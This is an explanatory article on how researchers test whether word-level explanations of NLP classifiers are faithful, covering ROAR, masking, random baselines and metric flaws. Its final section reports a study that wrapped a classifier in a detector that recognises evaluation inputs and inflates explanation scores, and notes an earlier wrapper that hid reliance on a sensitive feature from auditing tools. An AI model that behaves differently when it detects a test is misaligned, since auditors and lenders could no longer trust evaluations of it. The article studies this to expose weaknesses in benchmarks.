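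The same experiment shows that under ROAR, accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed, because the new model can learn from any that remain. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many removal levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

Redundancy is a bigger problem for ROAR than for an ordinary deletion test, because ROAR is affected by every copy of the evidence in the data, including copies that the original model ignored. Suppose the original classifier relies only on insult A and never learned to use insult B. Deleting A lowers its confidence, so {A} correctly gets a high comprehensiveness score. But a model retrained without A can learn to use B, so its accuracy may not fall at all.

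### Recursive ROAR

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, designed a version of ROAR to handle redundant evidence. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an attribution method picks "great", ordinary ROAR masks that word and retrains, but the new model can still use "liked". Recursive ROAR recomputes the attributions on the new model. A faithful attribution method should now pick "liked", which the next round masks as well.

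On the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, the recursive version matched the correct result exactly, but the ordinary version did not. Further tests covered up to four attribution methods on eight text datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM. On a dataset of long patient records used to detect diabetes, simple gradients counted as faithful only with the recursive version.

The faithfulness score is a percentage. Zero means the method does no better than masking random tokens, and 100 means performance drops immediately to its level on a fully masked text. No method was best in every case. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between an empty input and the real one, scored 56.7% for RoBERTa on SNLI (the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI) and −13.9% for the LSTM.

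Recursive ROAR removes tokens in steps of 10%, and a single step can still leave copies of the same evidence behind. On the diabetes records, masking about 51 tokens in one step with integrated gradients left RoBERTa's performance score at 65%. Masking only ten tokens, one at a time with retraining after each, lowered it to 55%. Choosing one token at a time evidently finds the remaining evidence more efficiently, but Madsen and colleagues could run only ten such steps.

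Recursive ROAR also can't test a single fixed rationale, such as one that a person highlighted, because it needs a method that can produce a new explanation for each new model.

Both versions can also leak the correct answer. If an attribution method picks "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, any review that still contains "bad" after masking must be positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Performance can then rise as more words are masked, as it did on one synthetic dataset. The paper argues that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores, which presumably matters more for heatmaps of images than for selected words.

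### Whether a retrained model can stand in for the original

The obvious objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained model rather than the model whose explanations are under test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy falls after the removal, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, they argue, the features were either useless to the model or redundant.

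This reply is reasonable for comparing attribution methods over a whole dataset, but weaker as evidence about one model. A fixed list of words such as "dull" and "terrible" would probably do well under ROAR for film reviews, even if the classifier under test relied mostly on the word "sister". ROAR would correctly show that the listed words carry information, but not that this classifier used them.

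Madsen and colleagues accept the objection and say that their scores describe a model architecture rather than a particular trained model. Such scores are of little use to a lender that has to explain a refusal by the model it runs. ROAR also can't assess a single explanation of a single decision, because it has to alter the whole dataset before retraining.

### Training a model on rationales

Carton and colleagues used retraining to ask how much of a rationale's poor performance comes from the model's unfamiliarity with short texts. They compared three versions of RoBERTa's accuracy:

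- trained and tested on full texts
- trained on full texts and tested on rationales
- trained and tested on rationales.

The second version, the usual sufficiency setting, measures what they call "incidental" fidelity, as opposed to the "potential" fidelity a rationale has once the model can adapt to it.

Training on rationales improved accuracy on rationales for four of the six datasets. In three of those four, the adapted model was also more accurate than the model trained and tested on full texts. The improvement was significant for e-SNLI, where accuracy had dropped considerably when the full-text model was given only rationales. Part of that drop therefore came from unfamiliar input, and e-SNLI's low raw sufficiency probably exaggerates how much evidence its rationales lack.

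However, the adapted model could also have learned from the highlighting itself. In e-SNLI, rationales cover nearly 40% of the words when the second sentence follows from the first, but only 16% when the two are unrelated. The share of words highlighted is therefore a clue to the answer, much like the codes that Yu and colleagues found in jointly trained generators.

This comparison also cannot detect redundancy. The adapted model would predict just as well from a rationale with one of two redundant insults as from a rationale with both. Carton and colleagues treat retraining and random ablation as fixes for separate problems and did not combine them, though they could have trained a model on randomly shortened rationales and used it to draw the fidelity curves.

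### Teaching the model to accept missing words

Another option is to train the model once on texts with random gaps and then run ordinary deletion tests on it. Hase and colleagues do this by adding a shortened copy of every training text to each batch. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the original. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On texts with random words missing, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and most of the differences between operators disappeared.

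Training on gaps also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues searched through random rationales for the one with the best score, using about 1,000 model runs per explanation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ERASER comprehensiveness of the best rationale fell from 0.558 for ordinary models to 0.316 for models trained on gaps. On SNLI, ERASER sufficiency, where lower is better, worsened from −0.015 to 0.154. Hase and colleagues attribute these changes to the fact that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. The ordinary models' good scores may therefore be due in large part to the damage that deletion does to the input.

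Redundancy could also explain the fall in comprehensiveness. If the classifier that relies only on insult A is trained with gaps, some comments will be missing A but still contain B and be labelled abusive, so the classifier may learn to use B as well. The comprehensiveness of {A} would then drop from 1 to 0, and both scores would be correct because the two models use different evidence. The published scores can't separate this effect from a reduction in damage.

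*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) answers the objection to ROAR with a similar method. The developer trains the model on masked text before deployment, so the tested model is the same as the deployed one. Half of each training batch stays intact, and each text in the other half has between 0% and 100% of its tokens masked. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa's normal performance did not suffer, though training took about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two synthetic datasets.

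Their results also cast doubt on the null difference, which depends on the model's output for an empty text. When they masked every token, models with ordinary training did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common class, while models trained with masking matched it. An ordinary model's output for an empty text may therefore be partly an artefact of training, and every normalised score depends on that output.

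A model trained on text with random gaps may still fail to handle gaps chosen by an attribution method. Madsen and colleagues checked this with a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations on the two kinds of masked text. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. They note that passing doesn't prove the inputs are familiar to the model, but earlier studies of masking had not checked.

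To test faithfulness, they mask the most important tokens, recompute the attributions to account for redundancy, and mask again, as in recursive ROAR but without retraining. Methods that work by masking tokens scored as the most faithful, perhaps partly because they resemble the test, an advantage that LIME also has in ERASER.

This method answers the objection most directly, but the developer has to plan for it, because a model already in use would have to be fine-tuned, which would change it slightly. The method also relies on the model having learned to handle mask tokens in its original training, as RoBERTa did. Madsen and colleagues leave extending it to text-generating models such as Llama for future work.

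### Fine-tuning a copy

As a compromise, F-Fidelity, the metric from Zheng and colleagues that removes random parts of an explanation, fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and uses that copy to test every attribution method being compared. Since the masks don't depend on any explanation, they can't leak the answer as ROAR's can. The test also caps removals so that no input loses more than inputs did during fine-tuning.

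In the F-Fidelity paper's tests, each metric ranks deliberately damaged versions of an explanation. When the metric removes important features, a correlation of −1 means the ranking is perfect. For one attribution method on a set of small photographs, F-Fidelity scored −0.60, ordinary deletion 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards. On SST film-review snippets, however, ordinary deletion with an LSTM already gave a perfect overall ranking, so the case for the correction is stronger for images than for text.

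Removing only part of an explanation also makes redundancy harder to detect. Suppose F-Fidelity removes half of {A, B} under model one. One insult remains, so the prediction never changes and the explanation scores 0. A pair of harmless words would also score 0. Deleting the whole explanation would distinguish the two pairs, since {A, B} has a comprehensiveness of 1.

### Hiding part of each token

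Zhao and Aletras, in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set to zero some of the numbers that represent each token, instead of removing whole tokens. For soft sufficiency, the chance of keeping each number equals the token's attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1. For soft comprehensiveness, it is 1 minus the score. If a token has a score of 0.8 and is represented by 1,000 numbers, soft sufficiency keeps about 800 of them and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 200. The rest of the calculation follows the normalised formulas, and the method doesn't require choosing a rationale length.

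Zhao and Aletras counted how often each metric ranked a real attribution method above random scores. For comprehensiveness, the average share rose from 0.394 with ordinary deletion to 0.529 with the soft version. For sufficiency, it rose from 0.349 to 0.462. The soft versions did better in most comparisons, but on news articles soft sufficiency scored 0.294, against 0.385 for the ordinary version. Choosing at random would give 0.5, so only soft comprehensiveness beat chance on average, and only slightly.

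The authors suggest that repetition is one reason for the poor results of ordinary deletion. In a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren, one method's top tokens included the drug's name several times, along with repeated function words. These tokens had a comprehensiveness of 0.813, slightly below the 0.853 of a more varied random selection. The soft scores were 0.984 for the method and 0.351 for the random selection. This example doesn't show that repetition was responsible, though, because soft scores also depend on how large the attribution scores are.

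In an extreme case, an attribution method could give every token a score of 0.9, which would not show which tokens matter. Its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores would probably still be high, because the sufficiency run would keep 90% of the numbers and the comprehensiveness run would keep only 10%.

### The 2026 correction

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this happens in practice. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews, using a version of the soft scores that keeps or blanks each token's whole list of numbers and measures the change in the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of for one class. The table shows some of their uncorrected results.

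| Source of the token scores | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM (the authors' own method) | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat all six established methods in this comparison, apparently because they kept many more words. Researchers have still used the uncorrected metrics to rank attribution methods. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) added the two soft scores together to compare ten methods on six language models, and their own method came first on every model. It is unclear whether correcting the metrics would change that ranking.

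Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores average a target value. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, but their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6. The tokens keep the same ranking, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarise each curve by the area under it.

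After the correction, every established method had higher average sufficiency than random on both Llama and Mistral-7B, but no method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one, it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, it led by 0.919 to 0.887 because of its score of 2.398 on BoolQ (this version of comprehensiveness can exceed 1). Without BoolQ, its average on that model would be about 0.55, slightly below those of attention and value zeroing.

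Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the top tokens wrongly. A text with most of its tokens blanked may also be too damaged for the models to interpret. Huang and Chan acknowledge that blanked tokens may still differ from natural text, so the correction makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the original problem.

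It does not remove the effect of redundancy either. Because this version blanks whole tokens at random, it works much like random ablation. Suppose an attribution method gives each of the two insults a score of 0.5 and every harmless word 0. If blanking causes no other damage, the averages match those of random ablation at a rate of 0.5, so sufficiency is higher than comprehensiveness under model one and lower under model two. The attribution is equally good in both cases, so a ranking based on only one of these scores would partly reflect whether the evidence was redundant or dependent.

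## Comparing a rationale with random ones of the same size

A sufficiency of 0.60 is good if most other selections of the same length score 0.10, but poor if they score 0.70. To find out which is the case, researchers score a random baseline in the same way as the rationale. The baseline contains the same number of words as the rationale, chosen at random from the whole text.

Random ablation also uses random words, but for a different purpose. In the ten-word comment with insults A and B, random ablation scores each insult in the rationale {A, B} separately to show how the two relate. A random baseline compares {A, B} as a whole with the other pairs of words in the comment to show whether it was a better choice than a random pair.

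Basu and Chakraborty (2026) turn this comparison into a statistical test in *ICE*. ERASER reports scores for randomly ordered tokens, so they are wrong to write that it has no random baselines. But those scores are averages over a dataset, which don't show how often a rationale beats random words on the same text.

### The ICE test

ICE normally keeps the top 20% of tokens as the rationale. Its score, "normalised score retention", is the simplified formula for normalised sufficiency. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 for the rationale "gorgeous, seductive" and 0.50 for an empty text, so the score is (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.

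The test then draws 50 random sets of the same size and scores each one. Two numbers summarise the comparison:

- Win rate = the share of random sets that score lower than the rationale
- p-value = (1 + the number of random sets that score at least as high) ÷ (the number of random sets + 1)

A tie therefore counts against the rationale in both. In the example, the rationale beats 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%, which the authors call strong faithfulness. But the p-value is 5 ÷ 51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rationale would have to beat at least 49 sets to get below it.

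A single text this short can almost never give a significant result. Ignoring punctuation, its five words form only ten pairs, so about one random draw in ten is the rationale itself, which ties and counts as a loss. Even the best possible pair would win only about 90% of the time. The average win rate over a dataset is therefore more useful.

The number of random sets also limits what the test can detect in a whole dataset. For BERT, Basu and Chakraborty report the share of texts with a significant result for four attribution methods on five datasets. Of these 20 shares, 17 are exactly zero and the others are 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4%. With the 100 random sets they used for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 101. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, at a level of 0.10, to correct for testing many texts. If they applied it to 500 texts together, no text could count as significant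 unless at least 50 reached that minimum. The share would then be either zero or at least 10%, so many of the zeros may reflect too few random draws rather than bad explanations.

### Deletion and retrieval infill

ICE repeats the test with a second operator, retrieval infill. This operator replaces the words outside the rationale with stretches of text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate the class. In the film example, "slow" and "familiar" take the place of deleted words. The rationale that won 92% of comparisons under deletion wins far fewer under retrieval infill, although the model and the score are the same.

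The new text makes the input longer and more like ordinary writing, but it may contain evidence of its own. Praise in the borrowed text could support a positive prediction even without the rationale, and criticism could outweigh a rationale that the model did rely on. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their filter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using attention and gradients as attributions. These are some of the win rates for attention:

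| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The first row has the largest gap, 44 points, and it would change which attribution method looks better. For the same model and task, gradients won about 83% of comparisons under each operator, so attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion and much worse under retrieval infill.

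Most gaps were much smaller. Across the 21 attention results on shorter texts, deletion's median lead over infill was 1.7 points, and only six gaps exceeded 8 points. On long film reviews, four of the seven models had higher win rates with infill, probably because deletion reduces a review to scattered fragments.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that a random baseline cancels the effects of unnatural inputs, since the random sets go through the same operator. It probably cancels some of them, but if it cancelled them all, the two operators should agree more closely than they do in the first row. A rationale can also be a readable phrase such as "would not recommend", while three random words are usually scattered across the text, so the random version may be more damaged at the same size.

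### Rationales that score worse than random

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call "anti-faithful". Gradients were the attribution method in 14 of the 18. Some of these failures seem real, because on a few short film reviews gradients ranked the word "a" above every adjective, and the resulting rationale lost to every random set under both operators.

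The other cases are less clear. Only two of the 18 win rates are below 40%, and several are between 47% and 50%. The lowest, 29.5%, is for GPT-2 with gradients on e-SNLI. In a separate test with three wordings of the prompt, GPT-2 got 31% to 34% of e-SNLI pairs right, about what guessing among three classes would achieve. The win rate for gradients ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording. It is hard to say what a faithful explanation would look like for a model whose accuracy is near chance.

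Redundancy can also give a low win rate to a rationale that has nothing wrong with it. The following calculation uses the ICE paper's definitions but is not in the paper. Suppose a text has 20 words, five of which are clues, and any one clue is enough for the full prediction. A four-word rationale (20% of the text) made up entirely of clues has a sufficiency of 1. Of the 4,845 possible sets of four words, only 1,365 contain no clues. The other 72% or so also score 1. The rationale therefore beats only about 28% of random sets, and ICE would label it worse than random.

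The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of clues. The last column counts each tie as half a win.

| Evidence in the 20-word text | Win rate, ties as losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive clue | 80% | 90% |
| Two interchangeable clues | 63% | 82% |
| Three interchangeable clues | 49% | 75% |
| Five interchangeable clues | 28% | 64% |
| Two clues, both needed | 97% | 98% |

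With three interchangeable clues, even a perfect rationale beats random sets of the same size less than 50% of the time. A 50% win rate isn't a sensible threshold for chance either. With five clues, a randomly chosen rationale would beat other random sets only 20% of the time, because most comparisons are ties. Counting each tie as half a win restores 50% as the chance level.

The test would do even worse if it used comprehensiveness. Deleting four words always leaves at least one of the five clues, so every four-word selection has a comprehensiveness of 0 and the perfect rationale never beats a random one.

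Using two operators doesn't solve this problem. If the replacement text is neutral, retrieval infill produces the same ties as deletion and the same win rate of 28%. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between operators as strong evidence whatever the result, but here both operators would give the same wrong verdict.

### Continuous scores

Exact ties are less common when a classifier gives finely graded probabilities. With the earlier points-based classifier (6 points per clue), one clue gives a probability of 0.95 and four give almost exactly 1, so the rationale with four clues beats every random set with fewer, and its win rate rises from 28% to 99.9%.

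This result is fragile because many of the wins are by 0.05 or less, and in a real model the harmless words in each set could easily shift the probability by more than that. If this noise made every near-tie a coin toss, the win rate would be about 64%.

ICE also reports an effect size, which is more stable than the win rate. It is the gap between the rationale's score and the average random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. For the perfect rationale, the effect size is 0.63 with the all-or-nothing classifier and 0.70 with the points-based one, both medium by the usual convention, while the win rates are 28% and 99.9%. The effect size is therefore a better guide than the win rate when a text repeats its evidence.

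Ties remain common when language models state their probabilities in words. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had two language models read 250 clinical-trial protocols and predict whether each trial would finish or stop early. Each model also quoted up to five pieces of evidence. Shen deleted the passages containing the quotations and asked for a new prediction, then repeated the test with random passages of similar number and length. The table also includes Shen's "concept probe", a simple classifier that adds up weights for the medical concepts it detects in the protocol.

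| Source of prediction and evidence | Average change, cited passages deleted | Average change, random passages deleted | Predictions exactly unchanged without cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 14% |
| Concept probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 0% |

For deepseek-v4-flash, deleting the cited passages had the same effect as deleting random ones on 34% of protocols. The cited passages had the larger effect on 61% of the rest, or about 40% of all protocols. Under ICE's rule, that counts as worse than random. If ties count as half, the figure rises to about 57%. The average changes also favour the cited passages, so "slightly better than random" is the fairer description.

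### Why a prediction may stay the same

Deleting the cited passages left 37% of predictions unchanged in Shen's study, for several possible reasons. The model may have cited passages it did not rely on, or the protocol may have contained the same evidence elsewhere. The model's estimate may also have changed too little to show, since deepseek-v4-flash used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5 percentage points. About 17% of its quotations did not match any passage in the protocol, so the deletion may have missed some of the evidence those quotations referred to. Comparing the results with those from deleting random passages does not distinguish between these explanations.

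For the concept probe, Shen could measure part of the redundancy directly. The probe counts a concept as present if it appears anywhere in the protocol, and 42% of the concepts it cited also appeared outside the cited passage. In those cases, deleting the passage leaves the concept's contribution intact, so the test understates how much the probe relied on the concept. Every prediction still changed at least slightly, presumably because the deleted passages also contained other concepts. A changed prediction therefore does not prove that the cited concept appeared only in the deleted passage.

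In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence for an answer and, separately, an unmarked sentence of the same length. In 63% to 78% of their development pairs, neither deletion changed the model's answer. To detect smaller effects, they compared the model's scores for every possible next token before and after each deletion, using 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores.

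On new questions where neither deletion changed the answer, this measure was higher for the marked sentence in 82.7% of pairs. The fall in the probability of the original answer was larger for the marked sentence in only 53.9%. Chance is 50%, because Lei and Liu count ties as half. The marked sentences evidently affected the models even when their answers stayed the same, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignored the deleted text.

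The measure does not show why the answer survived. The model may have found it elsewhere in the text, remembered it or guessed it. Another of their tests narrows the possibilities by using contexts that a dataset's makers had deliberately made unanswerable. The models still gave correct answers to 18% to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full context. Redundant text is unlikely to explain those cases, so memory and guessing are the likelier explanations.

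### Many small clues or a few redundant ones

Medical records often contain several measurements of the same thing. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests Cedar, a system that uses a language model to predict outcomes such as high blood pressure in children with diabetes. For each prediction, Cedar cites the supporting values from the child's record.

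In type 2 diabetes, masking one cited value at a time moved the predicted probability by 0.10 or more for only 8% of the values. Masking the ten most important cited values together moved it by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten random values from the same record, averaged over 20 draws per patient, so the cited values matter as a group. Gaps are common in these records, so masking a few values probably damages a record less than deleting words damages a sentence.

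Palacios and colleagues conclude that the predictions rest on many mutually supporting clues. The values could be redundant, so that one blood-sugar reading can replace another, or many values could each add a little. One could distinguish these cases by masking a value alone and then again after masking the other cited values. Masking a redundant value would have a much larger effect the second time, while masking a value with a small separate contribution would have about the same effect both times.

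Another experiment in the same study suggests that the records do contain redundant information. A language model predicted each outcome from its own history, such as earlier blood-pressure readings, both with and without the rest of the record. When the history was complete, adding the rest changed AUROC (0.5 is guessing) by between −0.005 and +0.018. When the researchers withheld so much history that the rest of the record predicted better than the remaining history, adding the rest raised AUROC by 0.076 on average, so it can evidently substitute for missing history. However, this experiment used separate prompts and measured accuracy over many patients, so it doesn't show which values were interchangeable in any one of Cedar's predictions.

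### Choosing a fair control

Random words make a weak control when they include much of the evidence. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) used Instagram comments that average only 12 to 15 words, so removing seven random words removes any particular insult about half the time. They therefore added an "unimportant" control, which avoids the words that annotators highlighted in offensive comments.

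With a random forest classifier, removing LIME's top seven words lowered the F1 score by 28 points, from 0.79. Removing seven random words lowered it by 19 points, and removing seven unimportant ones lowered it by 14. LIME did find influential words, but removing unimportant words had half as large an effect, even though most of the obvious evidence stayed in place. This could be because removing words damages the text or because the annotators missed some of the evidence. Classifying any comment with too few words left as "not offensive" may also have contributed.

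Some of the study's other comparisons are less fair. SHAP is an attribution method that averages each word's effect over many combinations of words. Removing the words it selected lowered the random forest's F1 by 39 points, the largest fall in the study. But SHAP selected about 12 words on average, nearly a whole comment, while the random selections contained about four. The researchers also doubt explanations from language models, because removing the words these models picked brought performance no closer to chance than removing random words did. But they tested random removal on the random forest and XGBoost, not on the language models, so the comparison mixes different classifiers.

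The study also reports F1 for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which predictions stayed the same. An offensive comment may keep its label because it contains a second insult. Carvalho and colleagues partly allow for exact repetition by removing every copy of the last word selected, but this doesn't help when the two insults are different words. A harmless comment may keep its label because no particular word made it harmless.

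*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) applies a similar control to passages in question answering. Among the passages that do not contain the correct answer, it deletes the one closest in length to the passage being tested. Accuracy was 81.4 points higher after this control deletion than after deleting the tested passage. The researchers had chosen questions that already showed a strong contrast, so the difference is not a reliable estimate for typical questions. The control passage was also checked only for the answer's wording, so it could still support the answer in other words.

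In the 20-word example, drawing the random sets only from the 15 harmless words would raise the perfect rationale's win rate from 28% to 100%. But a rationale with one clue and three harmless words would also win every time. Excluding copies of the evidence from the random sets stops redundancy from penalising a good rationale, but the comparison then no longer shows whether randomly chosen words would have done just as well.

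## How the metrics can be gamed and why they disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores come from running a classifier on incomplete texts. A developer can therefore raise a classifier's scores by making it behave differently on incomplete texts, without changing how it handles complete ones.

### A classifier that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built such a system. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) They took an ordinary BERT classifier and an attribution method, used the top 10% of tokens as the rationale, and then did the following:

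1. From every training text they made three inputs: the whole text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale.
2. They trained another BERT network, the "case detector", to tell these inputs apart. For the incomplete ones, it also had to name the class that the classifier had predicted for the whole text.
3. They put the detector in front of the classifier. Whole texts pass through to the classifier as before.
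4. If the detector recognises a rationale, the system gives the named class a probability of 1. If it recognises a text without its rationale, the system gives that class a probability of 0.

In their example, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 after the rationale is removed. ERASER comprehensiveness is the drop in probability, 0.3. The altered system still gives the full text 0.7 but gives the shortened text 0, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the maximum for this text.

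The table shows some of the results. Both scores use ERASER's scale, except that the sign of sufficiency is reversed so that higher is better for both.

| Dataset and source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
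| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| MultiRC, random words | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.29 |

The two scores can add up to at most 1 on this scale, and LIME's reached that limit on BoolQ after rounding. Sufficiency hardly changed on film reviews because the classifier was already confident when given only the rationale. The most worrying result is in the last row, where random words scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness on MultiRC, more than twice LIME's 0.31 with the ordinary classifier.

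Accuracy on whole texts stayed the same for film reviews and BoolQ. On MultiRC and FEVER, some versions lost up to 1.5 points of F1, presumably because the detector misclassified some whole texts as incomplete.

Normalising the scores would not help. With a perfect detector, both normalised scores would equal 1 for any rationale, as long as the null difference is above zero. Random ablation might at least raise suspicion. The detector would probably still recognise a rationale with a few words missing, and a remainder with a few words put back, so both curves would stay flat over much of their length. Flat curves are the pattern for irrelevant words, so they would look odd for a short rationale with perfect scores. Hsia and colleagues didn't test this.

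The inflated scores are correct in one sense, since deleting the rationale does change the altered system's output. But they no longer measure how the system treats ordinary texts, which is what most readers want to know. The trick is a threat to any benchmark where entrants supply both the classifier and the rationales, or to an audit where a lender supplies the model, but not to a researcher who compares attribution methods on a classifier that nobody has tampered with. Hsia and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used a similar wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

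Metrics that use a separate model as the evaluator can also be gamed. The EVAL-X metrics train an independent classifier on randomly masked texts and test whether it can predict the class from the rationale alone. They are meant to catch generators that encode the class in their choice of words, as in the one-word rationales that Yu and colleagues described. Hsia and colleagues got past them by taking the prediction of the classifier being explained and highlighting the words in the text that were most typical of that class in the training data. With ten such words per film review, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, close enough to the original classifier's 92.5% to escape detection under their 10% threshold. With 100 words, it was 92.4% accurate. The highlighted words are real evidence about the review, but the method selects them without using any information about how the original classifier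 reached its prediction.

### Searching for the highest score

A developer can also get high scores without changing the classifier. If a computer can score any rationale, it can search for the one with the best score. Zhou and Shah call this property of a metric its solvability. If a high score is what makes a rationale faithful, it is unclear why anyone should use LIME or gradients instead of searching for the highest-scoring rationale directly.

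Hase and colleagues searched random rationales for the best one, and a method called MaRC searches more systematically. According to *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, MaRC gives every token a mask value between 0 and 1, then adjusts these values so that the kept text makes the predicted class likely and the removed text makes it unlikely. It also penalizes long or scattered selections. In effect, MaRC searches for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

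Hsia and colleagues consider optimising a metric legitimate in itself, because benchmarks exist to encourage it. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, took real advances in computer vision. But they object that people can raise these explanation scores without a comparable advance.

For a fixed classifier, searching for rationales that score well seems legitimate. If a rationale has a sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of 1, it has the effects those scores measure, however it was found. But the scores are no longer independent evidence that the method works, because the search selects for them. The search also has the metric's faults. In the comment where either of two insults is enough, a search for the shortest fully sufficient rationale returns one insult and leaves out the other. It may also return fragments that score well only because the classifier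 behaves oddly on unnatural text.

### Court cases

The court study applied several tests to the same methods. It trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.77 on full texts. The study compared MaRC with standard attribution methods and with ISR. For each text, ISR tries several attribution methods and rationale lengths, then keeps the combination whose rationale changes the classifier's output most when masked. This is close to selecting for a high comprehensiveness score.

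| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC has the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores it optimizes. ISR does well on comprehensiveness but is barely above random on sufficiency. Attention looks no better than random on either score, yet the classifier did almost as well with only the words attention selected as with the full text. Both can be true because a classifier can become much less confident and still choose the right class.

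The researchers then ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. Attention now came first, and ISR did better than MaRC. They suggest that ISR and MaRC depend on whole spans of text rather than on individually important words. They ran ROAR partly to rule out differences in rationale length, but length can't explain why MaRC beat ISR on the normalised scores, because their figures work out at about 520 highlighted tokens per case for MaRC and 570 for ISR.

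Part of the reason is probably that MaRC's search optimised the normalised scores and not ROAR's. ROAR also doesn't test the original classifier, so attention may have highlighted words that are informative about court cases in general, even if that classifier's confidence didn't depend on them.

High scores did not make the rationales useful to lawyers. A legal expert judged ten cases from each method and found that the rationales neither supported the outcome nor were sufficient to infer it in seven of the cases for MaRC and nine for ISR. Many of the rationales were fragments such as "stated that, based".

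### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are to be expected, because highlighting some words leaves open what the highlighting claims. One reader may take "dull, terrible" to mean that the prediction depends on these words, and another that these words are enough to produce it. A metric has to settle on one claim, and they break this down into three choices:

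- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results of several comparisons.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the first two choices. Each uses a single comparison, so there is nothing to combine. A fidelity curve averages many comparisons made with parts of the rationale missing.

Infidelity, another published metric, tests the attribution scores themselves. It alters the input in various ways and checks whether the scores predict how far the output falls. When the alterations remove one word at a time, the formula is:

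- Infidelity = the average, over all words, of (the word's attribution score − the drop in output when that word is removed)²

Lower is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight metrics into this scheme, though ROAR falls outside it because it changes the model as well as the input.

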